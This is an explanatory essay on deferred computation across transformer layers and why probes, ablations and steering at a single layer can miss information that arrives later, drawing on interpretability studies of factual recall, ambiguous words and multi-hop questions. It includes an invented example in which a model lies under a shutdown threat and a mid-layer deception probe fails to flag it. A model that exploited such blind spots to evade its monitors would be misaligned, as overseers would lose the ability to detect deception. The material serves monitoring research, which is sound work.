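# Deferred computation across layers and what it means for safety interventions at a single layer

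## Layers, token positions and interventions at one layer

A large language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers to produce the next token. Nearly all current models use the transformer architecture, with anywhere from a dozen layers to about a hundred. A layer's activations are the numbers it computes for a given text. Researchers with access to a model's internals can read these numbers and change them while the model runs, and safety work relies on both. A monitor can check activations for signs of deception, and an engineer can shift them so that the model refuses harmful requests more often or makes fewer false statements. Many of these methods act at a single layer.

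A method applied at one layer can only work with information that has reached that layer. A word in the prompt may start to influence the answer only in late layers, or only once the model has begun to write. Deferred computation means that the model processes input information in later layers, or at later tokens, even though the information was available earlier. How much trouble this causes depends on whether the method reads, removes or adds information, and on where in the model the unprocessed information is stored.

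### The residual stream and attention

For each token position the model keeps a vector, a list of numbers to which every layer adds its output. The list has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. This vector is the residual stream. A layer has two parts: attention, which moves information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron or MLP, a small network that transforms the vector at each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update as follows, leaving out some rescaling steps:

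h′ = h(old) + Attention(h(old))

h(new) = h′ + MLP(h′)

Each layer computes new state = old state + attention output + MLP output, so the state at any layer is the token's starting vector plus everything the layers so far have written. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that information added by one layer therefore stays in the stream unless a later layer deletes it. They also found hints that some components do this by writing the negative of what they read.

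Attention consists of several heads working in parallel. At each position, a head computes a query from that position's state, and a key and a value from the state of every position it can read. The match between the query and each key sets the weight on the corresponding value. The head multiplies the weighted sum of the values by another matrix and adds the result to the stream at the reading position. In models that write text from left to right, attention is causal, meaning a position can read only itself and earlier positions. Only the last position of the prompt, called the answer position, can read the whole prompt. Its final state determines the next token.

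The transformer architecture does not fix the layer at which information moves from one token position to another. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (Tirosh, Amos and Geva, 2026) describes the attention channel as a step from a position's state after a given layer to the next layer up, at the same or a later position. When layer 20 runs at the answer position, it reads each earlier token's state after layer 19. Information from a word near the start of the prompt can therefore stay at that word's position for nineteen layers and move to the answer position at layer 20.

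### Tools for reading and changing activations

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that a researcher trains on labelled activations to detect a property, such as whether a statement is a lie. A linear probe computes score = w·h + b, where h is the activation and w and b are learned in training. For several tokens, the simplest version averages w·h over all of them. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) uses this as a baseline. If a probe performs well, the property can be read from the activations, but the model may not use it.

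The logit lens reads a middle layer's state as if it were the final one. It multiplies the state by the model's output matrix, logits = W·h, and lists the highest-scoring tokens. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in the 2020 post *interpreting GPT*, which included an apparent case of deferral. The test passage used the phrase "when people say plasma" twice. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, predicted the second "plasma" correctly, but the word became the top prediction only in the very last layers. A middle layer may hold information in a format that the output matrix cannot decode, so a word's late appearance under the lens only hints at deferral.

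The most common way to find a direction for a trait such as lying is to take the difference of means: v = mean activation over lying examples − mean activation over honest examples. This vector can be used as a probe, by measuring how far an activation h extends along it, or to steer the model, by replacing h with h + αv. The size of α sets the strength of the steering, and its sign determines whether the behaviour becomes more or less likely.

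Ablating a direction w means subtracting the part of the activation h that lies along it. The result, h − (h·w / ‖w‖²)w, has no component along w. Researchers also ablate whole parts of the model, such as attention heads, by setting their output to zero or to its average. Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another. If a researcher copies a state from a run about Japan into a run that asks for the capital of France, and the answer changes from Paris to Tokyo, then that state controls the output. Barez and colleagues measure the effect as the normal run's score minus the patched run's score.

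Each tool needs an intervention site, which consists of a layer, a set of token positions, and the generation steps at which the tool takes a reading or makes a change. A layer sweep repeats a measurement at every layer in turn. Such sweeps can locate both availability and commitment, which can be many layers apart. Information is available when it is present somewhere in the model where a probe can read it or a later layer can copy it. Commitment is the depth from which information at the answer position controls the output. "Plasma" was available at its first occurrence long before the model committed to repeating it.

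### An early picture of depth

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) tried to describe what layers do in general. They deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in eight models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families. Without retraining, the models kept 72–95% of their accuracy at predicting the next token. Most of the damage came from changing layers near the start or end of the model, and changing the first layer was catastrophic every time.

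They proposed four stages based on this and other measurements. Early layers join word pieces into words and names. The next layers build features of meaning. A probe for whether a word has the same sense in two sentences works best near the middle of the stack, where the logit lens still shows high uncertainty about the next token. From about the midpoint, neurons that promote particular tokens become more common, peaking at roughly 85% of the depth, and the prediction narrows. The last layers suppress information that no longer helps the prediction.

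The hypothesis of stages fits the gap between when information becomes available and when the model commits to an answer well, but it is a hypothesis about averages. The models had at most 6.9 billion parameters and the text was a random sample, so the stages describe when a typical prediction forms, not when a particular cue affects the answer. The deletion results also matter for interpreting ablations of a middle layer, because a small effect is normal there.

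### Three places where postponed work can happen

The answer position may already hold every input it needs but still require many more layers to compute the answer. Alternatively, the inputs may remain at their own token positions until later layers move them to the answer position.

An arithmetic experiment separates these two. Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, gave Llama-3-8B, a 32-layer model from Meta, sums of three numbers to complete in one token. They first blocked information from passing between tokens in the early layers by replacing each token's state with its average over many prompts that contained the same token but different numbers elsewhere. Accuracy on the sums that the model normally solves stayed high with the first 15 layers treated this way but collapsed with 16. They then let the last token attend to the others in just two layers, and in the remaining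 15 only to itself and the marker at the start of the text. The restricted model still solved 99.5% of those sums. In this experiment, the last token can therefore do the calculation alone after receiving information from the other tokens in only two layers, and that transfer can wait until after layer 15.

This shows what is enough for the task, but not how the untouched model does it, since that model may well move some information sooner. The result also varies by operation. Under the same restrictions, Llama-3-8B kept 71% of its correct multiplications, and Llama-3.1-8B kept about half. Still, the distinction holds for interventions. The last token has no information about the other numbers during the waiting period, so an intervention there can remove that information only after the transfer, when the sum itself may not have been computed yet.

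Work can also move to later generation steps. Once the model has produced a token, that token enters at the first layer, and every layer processes the longer text. Tirosh and colleagues point out that this is the only route by which a result from a deep layer can reach a shallow one, and that it is narrow, because one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits. As each new token passes up through the layers, it can also attend to the stored states of the whole prompt, and may pick up a cue that did not affect the first word of the answer.

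*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) used the logit lens to compare how DeepSeek V3, a large open-weights model, solved a chain of small equations under several conditions. When the model had to answer at once, the intermediate values appeared at the answer position, with earlier steps in earlier layers. When 25 meaningless dots separated the question from the answer, the values appeared in the same depth order but were spread across the dots. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the place where the model wrote it down.

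The dots raised accuracy from 31% to as much as 61% with the best filler. They helped only when they came after the question, as expected under causal attention, because dots before the question cannot attend to it. Brauer and colleagues also patched the stored states of 100 dots from one problem into another. The first problem's answer rose from about rank 236 to rank 15 among the candidate tokens, so the dots carry working results, although the patched model gave that answer in only 6.4% of cases. Strictly, filler that a user supplies in the prompt is a case of transfer through extra positions. When the model writes the filler itself, it is a case of deferral to later generation steps. Kimi K2.5, another open model, wrote its own filler in 71% of attempts, also with better accuracy. An intervention only at the last token of the question would come before most of this computation.

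### Effects that look like deferral

If an ablation at one layer leaves the behaviour unchanged, that does not prove that the model postponed any computation. The model may carry the same information along redundant parallel routes, so that all of it was present at that layer and the researcher removed only one of two copies. Barez and colleagues therefore warn that unchanged performance after a removal does not show that the information was unused. In self-repair, which *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) describes, the disturbance itself causes later components to compensate for the missing one. An intervention's effect can also shrink as later layers process it. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) measured this attenuation for injected vectors.

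Further measurements can distinguish these explanations. If the information is stored at another token, patching that token should change the answer at a depth where patching the answer position does not. If there are two redundant copies, removing both should have an effect even when removing only one does not. If there is self-repair, later components should produce different outputs in the normal and ablated runs. Attenuation can be measured directly by tracking how much of the added vector remains at each later layer.

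### An invented example with two cues

Suppose a researcher can measure a quantity called pressure along one direction at the answer position, and the model lies whenever pressure ends up above 2. The numbers here are invented. The prompt contains two cues. Cue A, such as an instruction to please the customer, has added 1 to the pressure by layer 12. Information about cue B, such as a threat of being shut down, stays at an earlier token until layer 20, where an attention head copies it to the answer position and adds 3. The total is 4, so the model lies.

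| Action at the answer position | Pressure after layer 12 | Final pressure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 4 | lie |
| Ablate the direction at layer 12 | 0 | 3 | lie |
| Add −4 at layer 12 | −3 | 0 | honest answer |
| Ablate the direction just after layer 20 | 1 | 0 | honest answer |

A probe at layer 12 reads 1, which is below the threshold of 2, so it flags nothing. Ablation at layer 12 removes that 1 but not the 3 that later layers add. Adding −4 at layer 12 works because the residual stream is a sum, and the order of its terms doesn't matter: 1 − 4 + 3 = 0. Deferral therefore harms reading and removal more directly than addition, because a probe or an ablation needs the information to be present where it is applied, whereas an added vector stays in the stream and offsets what later layers add.

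The addition works only if enough of the added vector survives to the end. If a fraction r survives, the final pressure is 4 − 4r, and the model lies again if r is below one half. The calculation also assumes that the head at layer 20 brings over the same 3 regardless of what happened in earlier layers. In a real model, the head's query comes from the state at the answer position, which the steering has changed, so the head might bring over more or less.

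Deferral still affects addition, because it leads people to choose the wrong strength. Someone who sets the strength by what is visible at layer 12 would subtract 1 and end up with 3. Someone who settles on −4 by trial and error will also apply −4 to prompts without cue B, and push an answer that was already honest down to −3.

The probe may do better than the table suggests. Training sets its threshold where it best separates the lying examples from the honest ones. If the two cues nearly always occur together in the training data, a reading of 1 will predict the lie quite well. The probe would then be using cue A as a proxy for both cues, and would fail on prompts where cue B appears alone.

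### Acting at every token position

Cue B is missing from the answer position at layer 12, so its information must be at another position. Suppose that cue B's own token already carries the 3 units, along the same direction. Ablating that direction at all positions at layer 12 then removes both the 1 unit at the answer position and the 3 units at cue B's token. The head at layer 20 has nothing left to copy to the answer position, so the final pressure is 0. Real models sometimes have this layout. *Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026) found that the subject of a factual question was available at its own token from the earliest layers but controlled the answer position only in late layers.

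Reading at all positions can help in the same way, depending on how the probe combines its scores. In a 20-token prompt where only these two tokens carry any pressure, the highest score is 3, which reveals the lie. The average is 4/20 = 0.2, which is lower than the reading at the answer position alone.

The method fails when the source token does not hold the information in the form that the intervention targets. An attention head transforms the information it moves, so cue B may be stored at its token as a plain fact about a shutdown and become pressure only when the head writes it to the answer position. Ablating the pressure direction at the source would then remove nothing. The result may also not exist at any source token. In the sums that Mamidanna and colleagues studied, the earlier tokens needed to supply only their own numbers, and none of them held a partial sum that could be ablated.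 At layer 12, the model may still be computing the meaning of a cue that depends on neighbouring tokens. An intervention restricted to the prompt misses any cue that first appears in the model's own output. By layer 24 the head has already copied cue B, so ablating it at the source is too late to change what the answer position received.

*One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) analyses how adding a vector to existing tokens changes the keys and values that later positions read. Steering at many positions therefore affects the answer by many paths and can overshoot. In the invented case, adding −4 at all positions turns the 3 at cue B's token into −1. The answer position then receives both that −1 and its own −4, and ends at −4 instead of 0.

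The steering strengths used in practice seem to support this. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) used difference-of-means vectors with a maximum strength of 50 on a Gemma model when steering only the last prompt token, 5 when steering all prompt tokens, and 3 when steering both prompt and output. The corresponding figures for a Llama model were 80, 5 and 3. According to the analysis in *One Token Can Be Enough*, applying the same vector at more positions does not necessarily make the result more robust to changes in the input.

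### Why researchers still work at one layer

Methods that act at one layer take little compute, and for monitoring they take far less than a separate model does. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) reports a linear probe with 5,377 parameters at layer 40 of Google's Gemma-3-27B. In preliminary tests on harmful prompts, probes on that layer outperformed much larger language models acting as monitors. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) estimates that a last-token probe adds about 2H operations, where H is the length of the state vector, while a separate monitor with P parameters that reads L tokens adds 2PL. That is roughly 11,000 operations for the Gemma probe and 16 trillion for a monitor with 8 billion parameters reading 1,000 tokens.

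Probes save compute by reusing activations that the model computes anyway. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) measured this saving in a working system, where even its slower probe design ran more than twice as fast as a pipeline with a small separate guard model. The saving disappears if a second large model has to process the text to produce the activations. *When Do Model Internals Help?* tested that setup and found that text monitors were also generally more accurate on full responses. Ten last-token probes would need only ten times 2H, so saving compute is also a poor reason to prefer one layer to several.

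The stronger reasons for intervening at one layer are that it involves few settings and is easy to test. To use a steering vector, a researcher chooses a layer, a set of positions and a strength, without retraining the model. In a 32-layer model, testing each layer takes 32 runs for each strength. Testing every pair of layers takes 496, and there are more than four billion possible subsets of layers. If behaviour changes after an intervention at one layer, the researcher also knows which change in the activations to examine.

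## Factual recall and word meaning: information that reaches the answer late

A model that completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" has to recall a fact it learned in training. The relation, "capital of", determines what kind of answer fits, and the entity, "France", determines which answer of that kind is correct. A researcher can change each part of the prompt separately. Agarwal asked at what depth each part begins to control the output from the answer position, which here is the word "is".

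### Patching one prompt into another

Agarwal tested four open models with roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters on eight families of short prompts. In two families, the answers are capitals and official languages. In the other six, they are past tenses, present participles, plurals, opposites, comparatives and chemical symbols, so an "entity" can also be a verb like "walk" or a metal like gold. In every trial, Agarwal patched the answer position of one prompt, the receiver, with the state from another prompt, the donor, at the same layer.

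Suppose the receiver is capital(France) and the donor is language(France), so the prompts differ only in the relation. If the output changes from "Paris" to "French", the copied state controls which relation the model applies. If the donor is instead capital(Japan), only the country differs, and the test succeeds when the output changes to "Tokyo". Agarwal ran both tests at every second layer. The onset is the first tested layer where the success rate passes 0.4 and stays above it at the next tested layer.

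| Model | Layers | Relation onset | Entity onset | Gap | Gap at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 6 | 18 | 12 | 4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 16 | 32 | 16 | 10 |
| Phi-2 | 32 | 14 | 24 | 10 | 6 |

At many of the layers between the two onsets, copying in another prompt's state at the answer position can turn a question about capitals into one about languages, but copying in the state from the Japan prompt almost never produces "Tokyo".

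The gap narrows as the threshold rises, as the last column shows. Nearly all of the narrowing comes from the relation, because its transfer rises more gradually across layers than the entity's. In Llama-3-8B, relation transfer passes 0.2 at layer 4 and 0.5 only at layer 14, whereas entity transfer passes 0.2 at layer 18 and 0.5 at layer 20. The smaller gaps are probably the fairer ones to quote, since "control" suggests that the donor decides the answer more often than not. The order is more certain than the size of the gap, since the relation came first in all 16 combinations of model and threshold that Agarwal tried.

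In the relation test, a successful patch from language(France) might simply copy the donor's own answer, "French". Agarwal therefore also patched from language(Japan) into capital(France), where a copied answer would be "Japanese" and "French" can only come from applying the donor's relation to the receiver's country. At the layer where this worked best in each model, the combined answer appeared in 79–86% of trials and the copied one in at most 11%. In Llama-3-8B, that was layer 14, where no copied answers appeared.

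### Relation and entity in conflict

Patching with the same pair of prompts at every tested layer puts the two signals in direct conflict. Patches in middle layers mostly produce "French", while those in late layers mostly produce "Japanese". The output switches at layer 18 in Llama-3-8B, and in every model the switch falls within two layers of the entity onset. Random vectors produced either outcome in fewer than 1% of trials, so disturbing the state alone does not cause the pattern.

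Agarwal counts "Japanese" as a win for the entity, but that answer requires the donor's relation as well as its country, so the donor's complete answer prevails in late layers. Donors from unrelated prompts had a similar effect. At their peak, in late layers, they overwrote the output in 92–97% of trials, while the relation alone never carried over in more than 3%. By that depth the answer position controls the whole output, so the late half of the conflict test provides little evidence about the entity in particular.

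### Where the country is before layer 20

The late onset could simply mean that the model hasn't processed the country before then. To test this, Agarwal patched 83 pairs of prompts that had the same relation but different entities. One patch replaced the state at the answer position, as before. The other replaced the state at the entity's token, putting the "Japan" state where "France" had been.

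In early and middle layers, patching the entity's token changed the answer in 90–100% of cases, while patching the answer position changed it in about 2.4%. In late layers, patching the entity's token changed the answer in only 2–4% of cases, while patching the answer position changed it in 88–97%. In Llama-3-8B, the switch happened between layers 20 and 22. The country was therefore available at its own token long before the model produced an answer at the final token.

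The early successes prove little on their own, because overwriting the state of "France" at layer 2 is almost the same as typing "Japan" in the prompt. How long the patch keeps working and how completely it then stops are more informative. The information needed from the entity's token must have reached later positions by about layer 20, because changing the token's state after that doesn't affect the answer.

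The right layer for an ablation depends on the position, as in the invented example with two cues. In Llama-3-8B, ablating information about the country at the answer position removes almost nothing before about layer 18, and ablating it at the country's own token has almost no effect after about layer 22.

In the prompt "The capital of France is", the relation comes before the entity, so the token "France" can attend to "capital of". The model could begin to compute "Paris" at that token, well before layer 20. Patching that token in the middle layers may therefore transfer part of the answer along with the country.

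### Steering at different depths

Agarwal also built relation and entity steering vectors. A relation vector is the mean difference between prompts that share an entity but differ in relation, and an entity vector is the difference between prompts for two particular entities. The table gives the share of trials in which adding the vector at strength 1 produced the intended answer. Adding random directions produced the intended answer in at most 1.5% of trials.

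| Model | Relation, middle layers | Entity, middle layers | Relation, late layers | Entity, late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.626 | 0.065 | 0.612 | 0.867 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.768 | 0.162 | 0.589 | 0.952 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.620 | 0.009 | 0.407 | 0.430 |
| Phi-2 | 0.682 | 0.253 | 0.764 | 0.859 |

Entity steering in middle layers is probably weak because the steering vector contains very little information about either country. At the answer position in a middle layer, the states for capital(France) and capital(Japan) are nearly the same, because neither country's information has reached that position. Subtracting one from the other therefore leaves almost nothing about either. Adding the vector early is probably not the problem, since a vector added at layer 12 should still be in the residual stream when the country's information arrives at layer 20. Adding a vector from a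 late layer at a middle one would test this explanation. If the model then answered "Tokyo", the middle layers would be steerable, and the original vector would have failed because it was extracted too early.

The same problem could affect any difference-of-means vector. If the cue that makes a model lie reaches the answer position only in late layers, a vector extracted at that position from a middle layer will leave the cue out, and increasing the vector's strength will amplify whatever else separates the two sets of prompts. Agarwal did not test honesty or refusal, so this is a prediction for safety work.

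### The earlier finding by attention knockout

Agarwal's ordering confirms an older result. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) found in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* that information from the relation reaches the last position before information from the subject (their term for the entity) in GPT-2 and GPT-J. They used about 1,200 factual prompts per model, such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the models complete with "Apple".

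Their method, attention knockout, prevents one position from attending to another over a window of neighbouring layers. When they blocked the last position from reading the subject's tokens in middle-to-upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking it from reading the other tokens, which express the relation, lowered the probability by 35–45%, and this effect came from earlier layers. The relation tokens had their effect before the subject's tokens whether the prompt put the subject first or later.

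A drop in probability after a knockout shows that the model needs that route, while a successful patch shows that the copied state is enough to determine the answer. A knockout can miss information that has already moved between the two positions in earlier layers, which is why Geva and colleagues blocked several layers at a time. Patching replaces the whole state, however the information got there. Earlier work had also moved relation information between prompts. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) credits a 2024 experiment with isolating this information at the final token and transplanting it. Agarwal adds the measured gap across four newer models, the conflict test and the comparison of the two patching positions.

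Geva and colleagues also examined the subject's token in the layers before its information reaches the answer. They read the token's state with the logit lens and counted how many of the 50 highest-scoring tokens were words associated with the subject. For "Iron Man" these included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. Switching off ten consecutive early MLPs at that token reduced the share by about 88%, while switching off attention there reduced it by less than 30%.

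At layer 3, the entity's token holds little more than a name, while at layer 15 it holds a collection of associated facts. An ablation at either layer comes before the transfer, but a direction that works at one may not exist at the other. Knowing where a fact is stored is also not enough to determine where to edit it.

### Does the country arrive, or the finished answer?

A late patch from capital(Japan) succeeds when the model outputs "Tokyo", which could happen in two ways. The answer position might receive "Japan" and then look up the capital, or it might receive "Tokyo" already worked out. Neither Agarwal's entity test nor the late half of the conflict test can distinguish the two.

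Other evidence suggests that attention brings the finished answer to the last position. Geva and colleagues decoded what attention adds to that position at each layer of GPT-2. For 68.2% of prompts, the top word in at least one of these updates was the word the model went on to output. The same word ranked around 1,000th on average at the subject's token, so the attention heads select it during the transfer instead of copying the top word. Ablating "Paris" at the token "France" could therefore miss the information the heads use to produce "Paris".

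*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) used the tuned lens, a logit lens with a trained correction for each layer. In Llama-3-8B, one-token answers to factual prompts first became readable at about layer 20, which also matches Agarwal's entity onset for that model. When an answer had several tokens, its first token appeared only at about layer 25. The prompts came from a different dataset than Agarwal's, so the exact match may be partly luck.

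If this reading is right, Agarwal's result is still a case of deferral, since the answer position lacks the entity's information for most of the layers. But "entity commitment" then means little more than the arrival of the answer. There may be no layer where the answer position holds the country but hasn't yet looked up its capital, in which case no intervention there could remove the country before the lookup. A sharper test would take the late-layer difference vector between capital(Japan) and capital(France) and add it to a prompt about the language of France. If the model answered "Japanese", that would mean the vector carried the country, while "Tokyo" would mean it carried the answer.

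Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, studied how models recall facts that change over time. They used prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", where the year determines whether the answer is Real Madrid or Juventus. In four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, they found that information about the year moves to the tokens of the player's name in early-to-middle layers, and directly to the last position from the middle layers onward.

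To study the direct route, Niwa and colleagues isolated what attention at the last position takes from the year in one run and added it to a run with a different year. This restored 37–49% of the difference in preference between the two answers, but no more than about 1% when they held the MLP outputs at the last position fixed. The year therefore reaches the answer position without favouring either club, and MLPs in the upper layers turn it into a preference. On this route the transfer happens late and the computation happens later still, so removing the year at the last position after it arrives, but before those MLPs run, could still change the answer.

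The two routes also show how an ablation at one site can mislead. Their effects on the answer are roughly additive, and in 73–82% of the prompts where at least one route helped, both did. Removing the year's influence from the player's name therefore leaves the direct route intact. The relative contribution of each route also varies with the type of question. The route through the name accounted for 64–75% of the combined effect for political offices but only 20–46% for sports teams, so a site chosen using questions about offices would be a poor choice for questions about teams. The year came before the name in all of these prompts, and under causal attention the route through the name exists only in that order.

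### How far the recall results carry

Agarwal's prompts are short and uniform, and only the first token of the answer counts. Each family of prompts has between 12 and 33 items. Agarwal did not test longer questions in natural language or questions that need several steps. The models are also far smaller than the strongest current systems, and Agarwal warns against treating the layer numbers as universal.

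The entity onset varies across the four models, from 62–64% of the depth in the two Llama models to 75% in Phi-2 and 89% in Qwen2.5-3B. The components that recall facts may also differ. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, found that early MLPs matter most at the subject's token in GPT and Llama models, as Geva and colleagues had reported, but that early attention contributes more in models based on Qwen. Someone who finds a good layer for an intervention in Llama therefore has little reason to expect the same relative depth to work in Qwen.

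Diffusion language models help show which features of factual recall depend on causal attention. They fill in masked words anywhere in a text, and every position can attend to every other, including those to its right. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, traced factual recall in one of them, LLaDA-8B. The first layer already merges the wording of the relation into the subject's token, whereas models with causal attention can keep the two separate. Yet the subject's token still held the decisive information through about layer 24, and the masked answer position became decisive only in layers 25 to 28. That position could have attended to the subject from the first layer onward, as the last position in an ordinary model can, so the models seem to learn this late transfer in training.

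### Ambiguous words

Deferral also affects how a model interprets a word. Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun (2024), in *Racing Thoughts*, gave the chat model Gemma-2-9B prompts that mention a fishing rod, then a bank, and then ask whether the bank is a geographical feature. The model has to incorporate the fishing cue into its representation of "bank" and use that representation at the question's tokens. Both processes run through the same stack of layers. If the model uses the representation at the question's tokens before it includes the cue, the model may answer as though the bank were a financial institution.

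When Lepori and colleagues blocked attention to the cue in groups of five layers, accuracy fell if the layers were in the first half of the model and hardly changed if they were later. Under the logit lens, correct and incorrect answers began to diverge around layer 20, close to where blocking stopped affecting accuracy. Adding unrelated sentences to the prompt lowered accuracy sharply and made "bank" take on the right meaning in later layers. Here deferral causes errors in the unmodified model, because information about the right sense can arrive at "bank" too late for the model to use it when processing the question. Correcting the state of "bank" after the middle layers would be too late for the same reason. These prompts are closer to ordinary questions than Agarwal's templates, although Lepori and colleagues chose conditions in which the model was right about half the time.

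In that experiment the cue comes before the ambiguous word. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the opposite order in *Mechanistic Insights into Deferred Semantic Drift in LLMs*. They assembled 4,090 pairs of sentences with the same opening, one ending literally and the other metaphorically, and ran them mainly through Gemma models. For example, "This key" might be followed by a door that it fails to open or by new possibilities that it opens up.

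They report that the state of "key" is practically the same in both sentences at every layer. Causal attention guarantees this, so the result confirms how the architecture works and is not evidence about meaning. A probe on that token cannot detect which sense the word has in the sentence, and probing other layers will not help, because no layer at that position receives the information.

The evidence for deferral has to come from the later tokens. Zeng and colleagues measured what the tokens in the ending take from the ambiguous word through attention. For each head they multiplied the attention weight by the word's value vector:

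contribution = attention weight × value vector of the ambiguous word

These contributions, averaged over heads and over the tokens of the ending, differed most between the literal and metaphorical sentences in layers 10 to 22.

The paper describes the contributions as packets of information that depend on context, but the formula supports a narrower claim. The value vector comes from the word's own state, which is identical in both sentences, so only the weights can differ. Later tokens draw on the word through different heads and to different degrees, but the information each head can take from it stays the same. Two different endings would probably produce somewhat different weights even if both were literal. Comparing literal endings with one another would show how much of the peak is related to metaphor.

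Their steering test is more direct. They let the ambiguous word attend to the whole sentence, which the model normally prevents, and computed the difference between the word's literal and metaphorical states. They then added this difference vector to the word's state in an ordinary run. The model continued "This is the key" with text about an old filing cabinet when steered towards the literal sense, and about moving forward confidently when steered towards the metaphorical one. GPT-5 classified the continuations, and the share of metaphorical ones rose with the strength of the vector.

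This shows that later tokens read the word's state and that changing that state can change the meaning of what follows. It doesn't show that the model resolves the ambiguity this way when the prompt already contains the ending, because the steering test had no ending to interpret. The vector also comes from states that never occur in normal use. Together, the attention measurements and the steering test make deferred interpretation plausible and suggest looking for it in the later tokens.

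### Image tokens after layer 12

An intervention can also come too late if it changes tokens that the model no longer uses. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) studied LLaVA-Next 7B, which turns a picture into image tokens and passes them through a language model along with the text. They set the residual stream at all image tokens to zero at one layer and asked the model to describe the picture. This ruined the description in early layers but had almost no effect after layer 12, which suggests that the necessary information had already reached the text tokens by then.

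The ablation alone is limited evidence, because its score measured whether the description was coherent, and a fluent description of the wrong object would also score well. Rajaram and colleagues measured content in a separate steering experiment. They built vectors for 50 random pairs of image classes and added them at every image token. For example, steering a photograph of hay bales towards "pizza" produced a description of a picnic. The vectors worked best in early and middle layers and lost influence with depth, as expected if the model stops reading the image tokens.

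Linear probes could still identify the picture's class from the image tokens throughout the model. A monitor on those tokens in a late layer could therefore classify the picture correctly, even though steering the same tokens at that layer has little effect on the description.

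## Multi-step questions: whether harder inputs are processed in later layers

Completing "The capital of France is" takes one lookup, but completing "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" takes two, because the model has to identify John Lennon as the performer before it can recall that his spouse was Yoko Ono. Researchers call each lookup a hop and the unstated middle result the bridge entity. A model that answers immediately passes through its layers only once, so if it does look up Lennon's spouse, it must do so in later layers than those that identified Lennon.

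Each extra step could therefore push the remaining computation into later layers. An intervention at a fixed layer might then work for easy questions but come too early for hard ones. Researchers disagree about whether models behave this way, partly because they have measured different things.

### Evidence that the second step starts late

The case for postponement starts with *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024), which built 82,020 two-hop questions from Wikidata and tested six Llama and Pythia models with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters. The study excluded questions that a model could answer by a shortcut, such as by completing "The spouse of Imagine is" with Yoko Ono. For each model, the study then compared questions the model answered correctly with questions it got wrong even though it knew both facts separately.

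They read the states with Patchscopes, which copies a state into a placeholder in another prompt and has the model describe what the placeholder stands for. If the model describes John Lennon, the state contains that entity. The table gives the average layer at which this first worked, for questions the model answered correctly and for those it got wrong.

| Model | Layers | Bridge at the song's token (correct / failed) | Answer at the last token (correct / failed) |
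|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 / 9.1 | 16.2 / 17.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 / 7.4 | 16.9 / 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 / 11.9 | 13.5 / 17.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 / 29.2 | 30.7 / 35.9 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 / 4.9 | 14.1 / 13.6 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 / 6.3 | 13.5 / 17.2 |

The bridge entity comes before the answer in every row of the table. Biran and colleagues also argue that failures happen because the model identifies the bridge entity too late, but the table supports this less well. The bridge entity appears later in failed questions for four models, though by only 0.2 layers in one of them, and slightly earlier for the other two. The averages also exclude the many questions where Patchscopes never detected the entity.

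Their better-known evidence for this explanation comes from back-patching, in which they recorded a token's state at a later layer, ran the same prompt again, and inserted that state at an earlier layer. The model could then process "John Lennon" in layers it had already passed, which may store facts about Lennon's spouse. Back-patching the last token corrected the model's answers to 36–62% of the failed questions, depending on the model, and back-patching the song's token corrected 32–66%.

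These rates are upper limits, because a question counted as rescued if any pair of layers produced the right answer, and a 32-layer model has 496 such pairs. With that many attempts, some rescues may come from disturbing the model until it happens to give the right answer. Biran and colleagues say that back-patching isn't a practical way to answer questions, because only some pairs work and nobody knows in advance which ones. The result is still hard to explain if depth doesn't matter at all, since the inserted state contains only what the model computed itself.

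*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a similar sequence using the logit lens. In the model it examined, the transition between the hops occurred at layer 5, and the final answer became more probable only in later layers.

### Longer chains do not follow the same order

*Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that answers to four-hop questions become readable in earlier layers than answers to two-hop questions. If each hop needed its own group of layers, they should appear later. Liu, Liu and colleagues applied Patchscopes to questions with two to four hops that GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B had answered correctly. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge entity in two-hop questions first became readable at the subject's token at layer 4.6 on average, and the answer at the last token at layer 10.1. In four-hop questions, the answer was readable at the last token by layer 4.2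 on average, before the first bridge entity became readable at the subject's token at layer 5.6.

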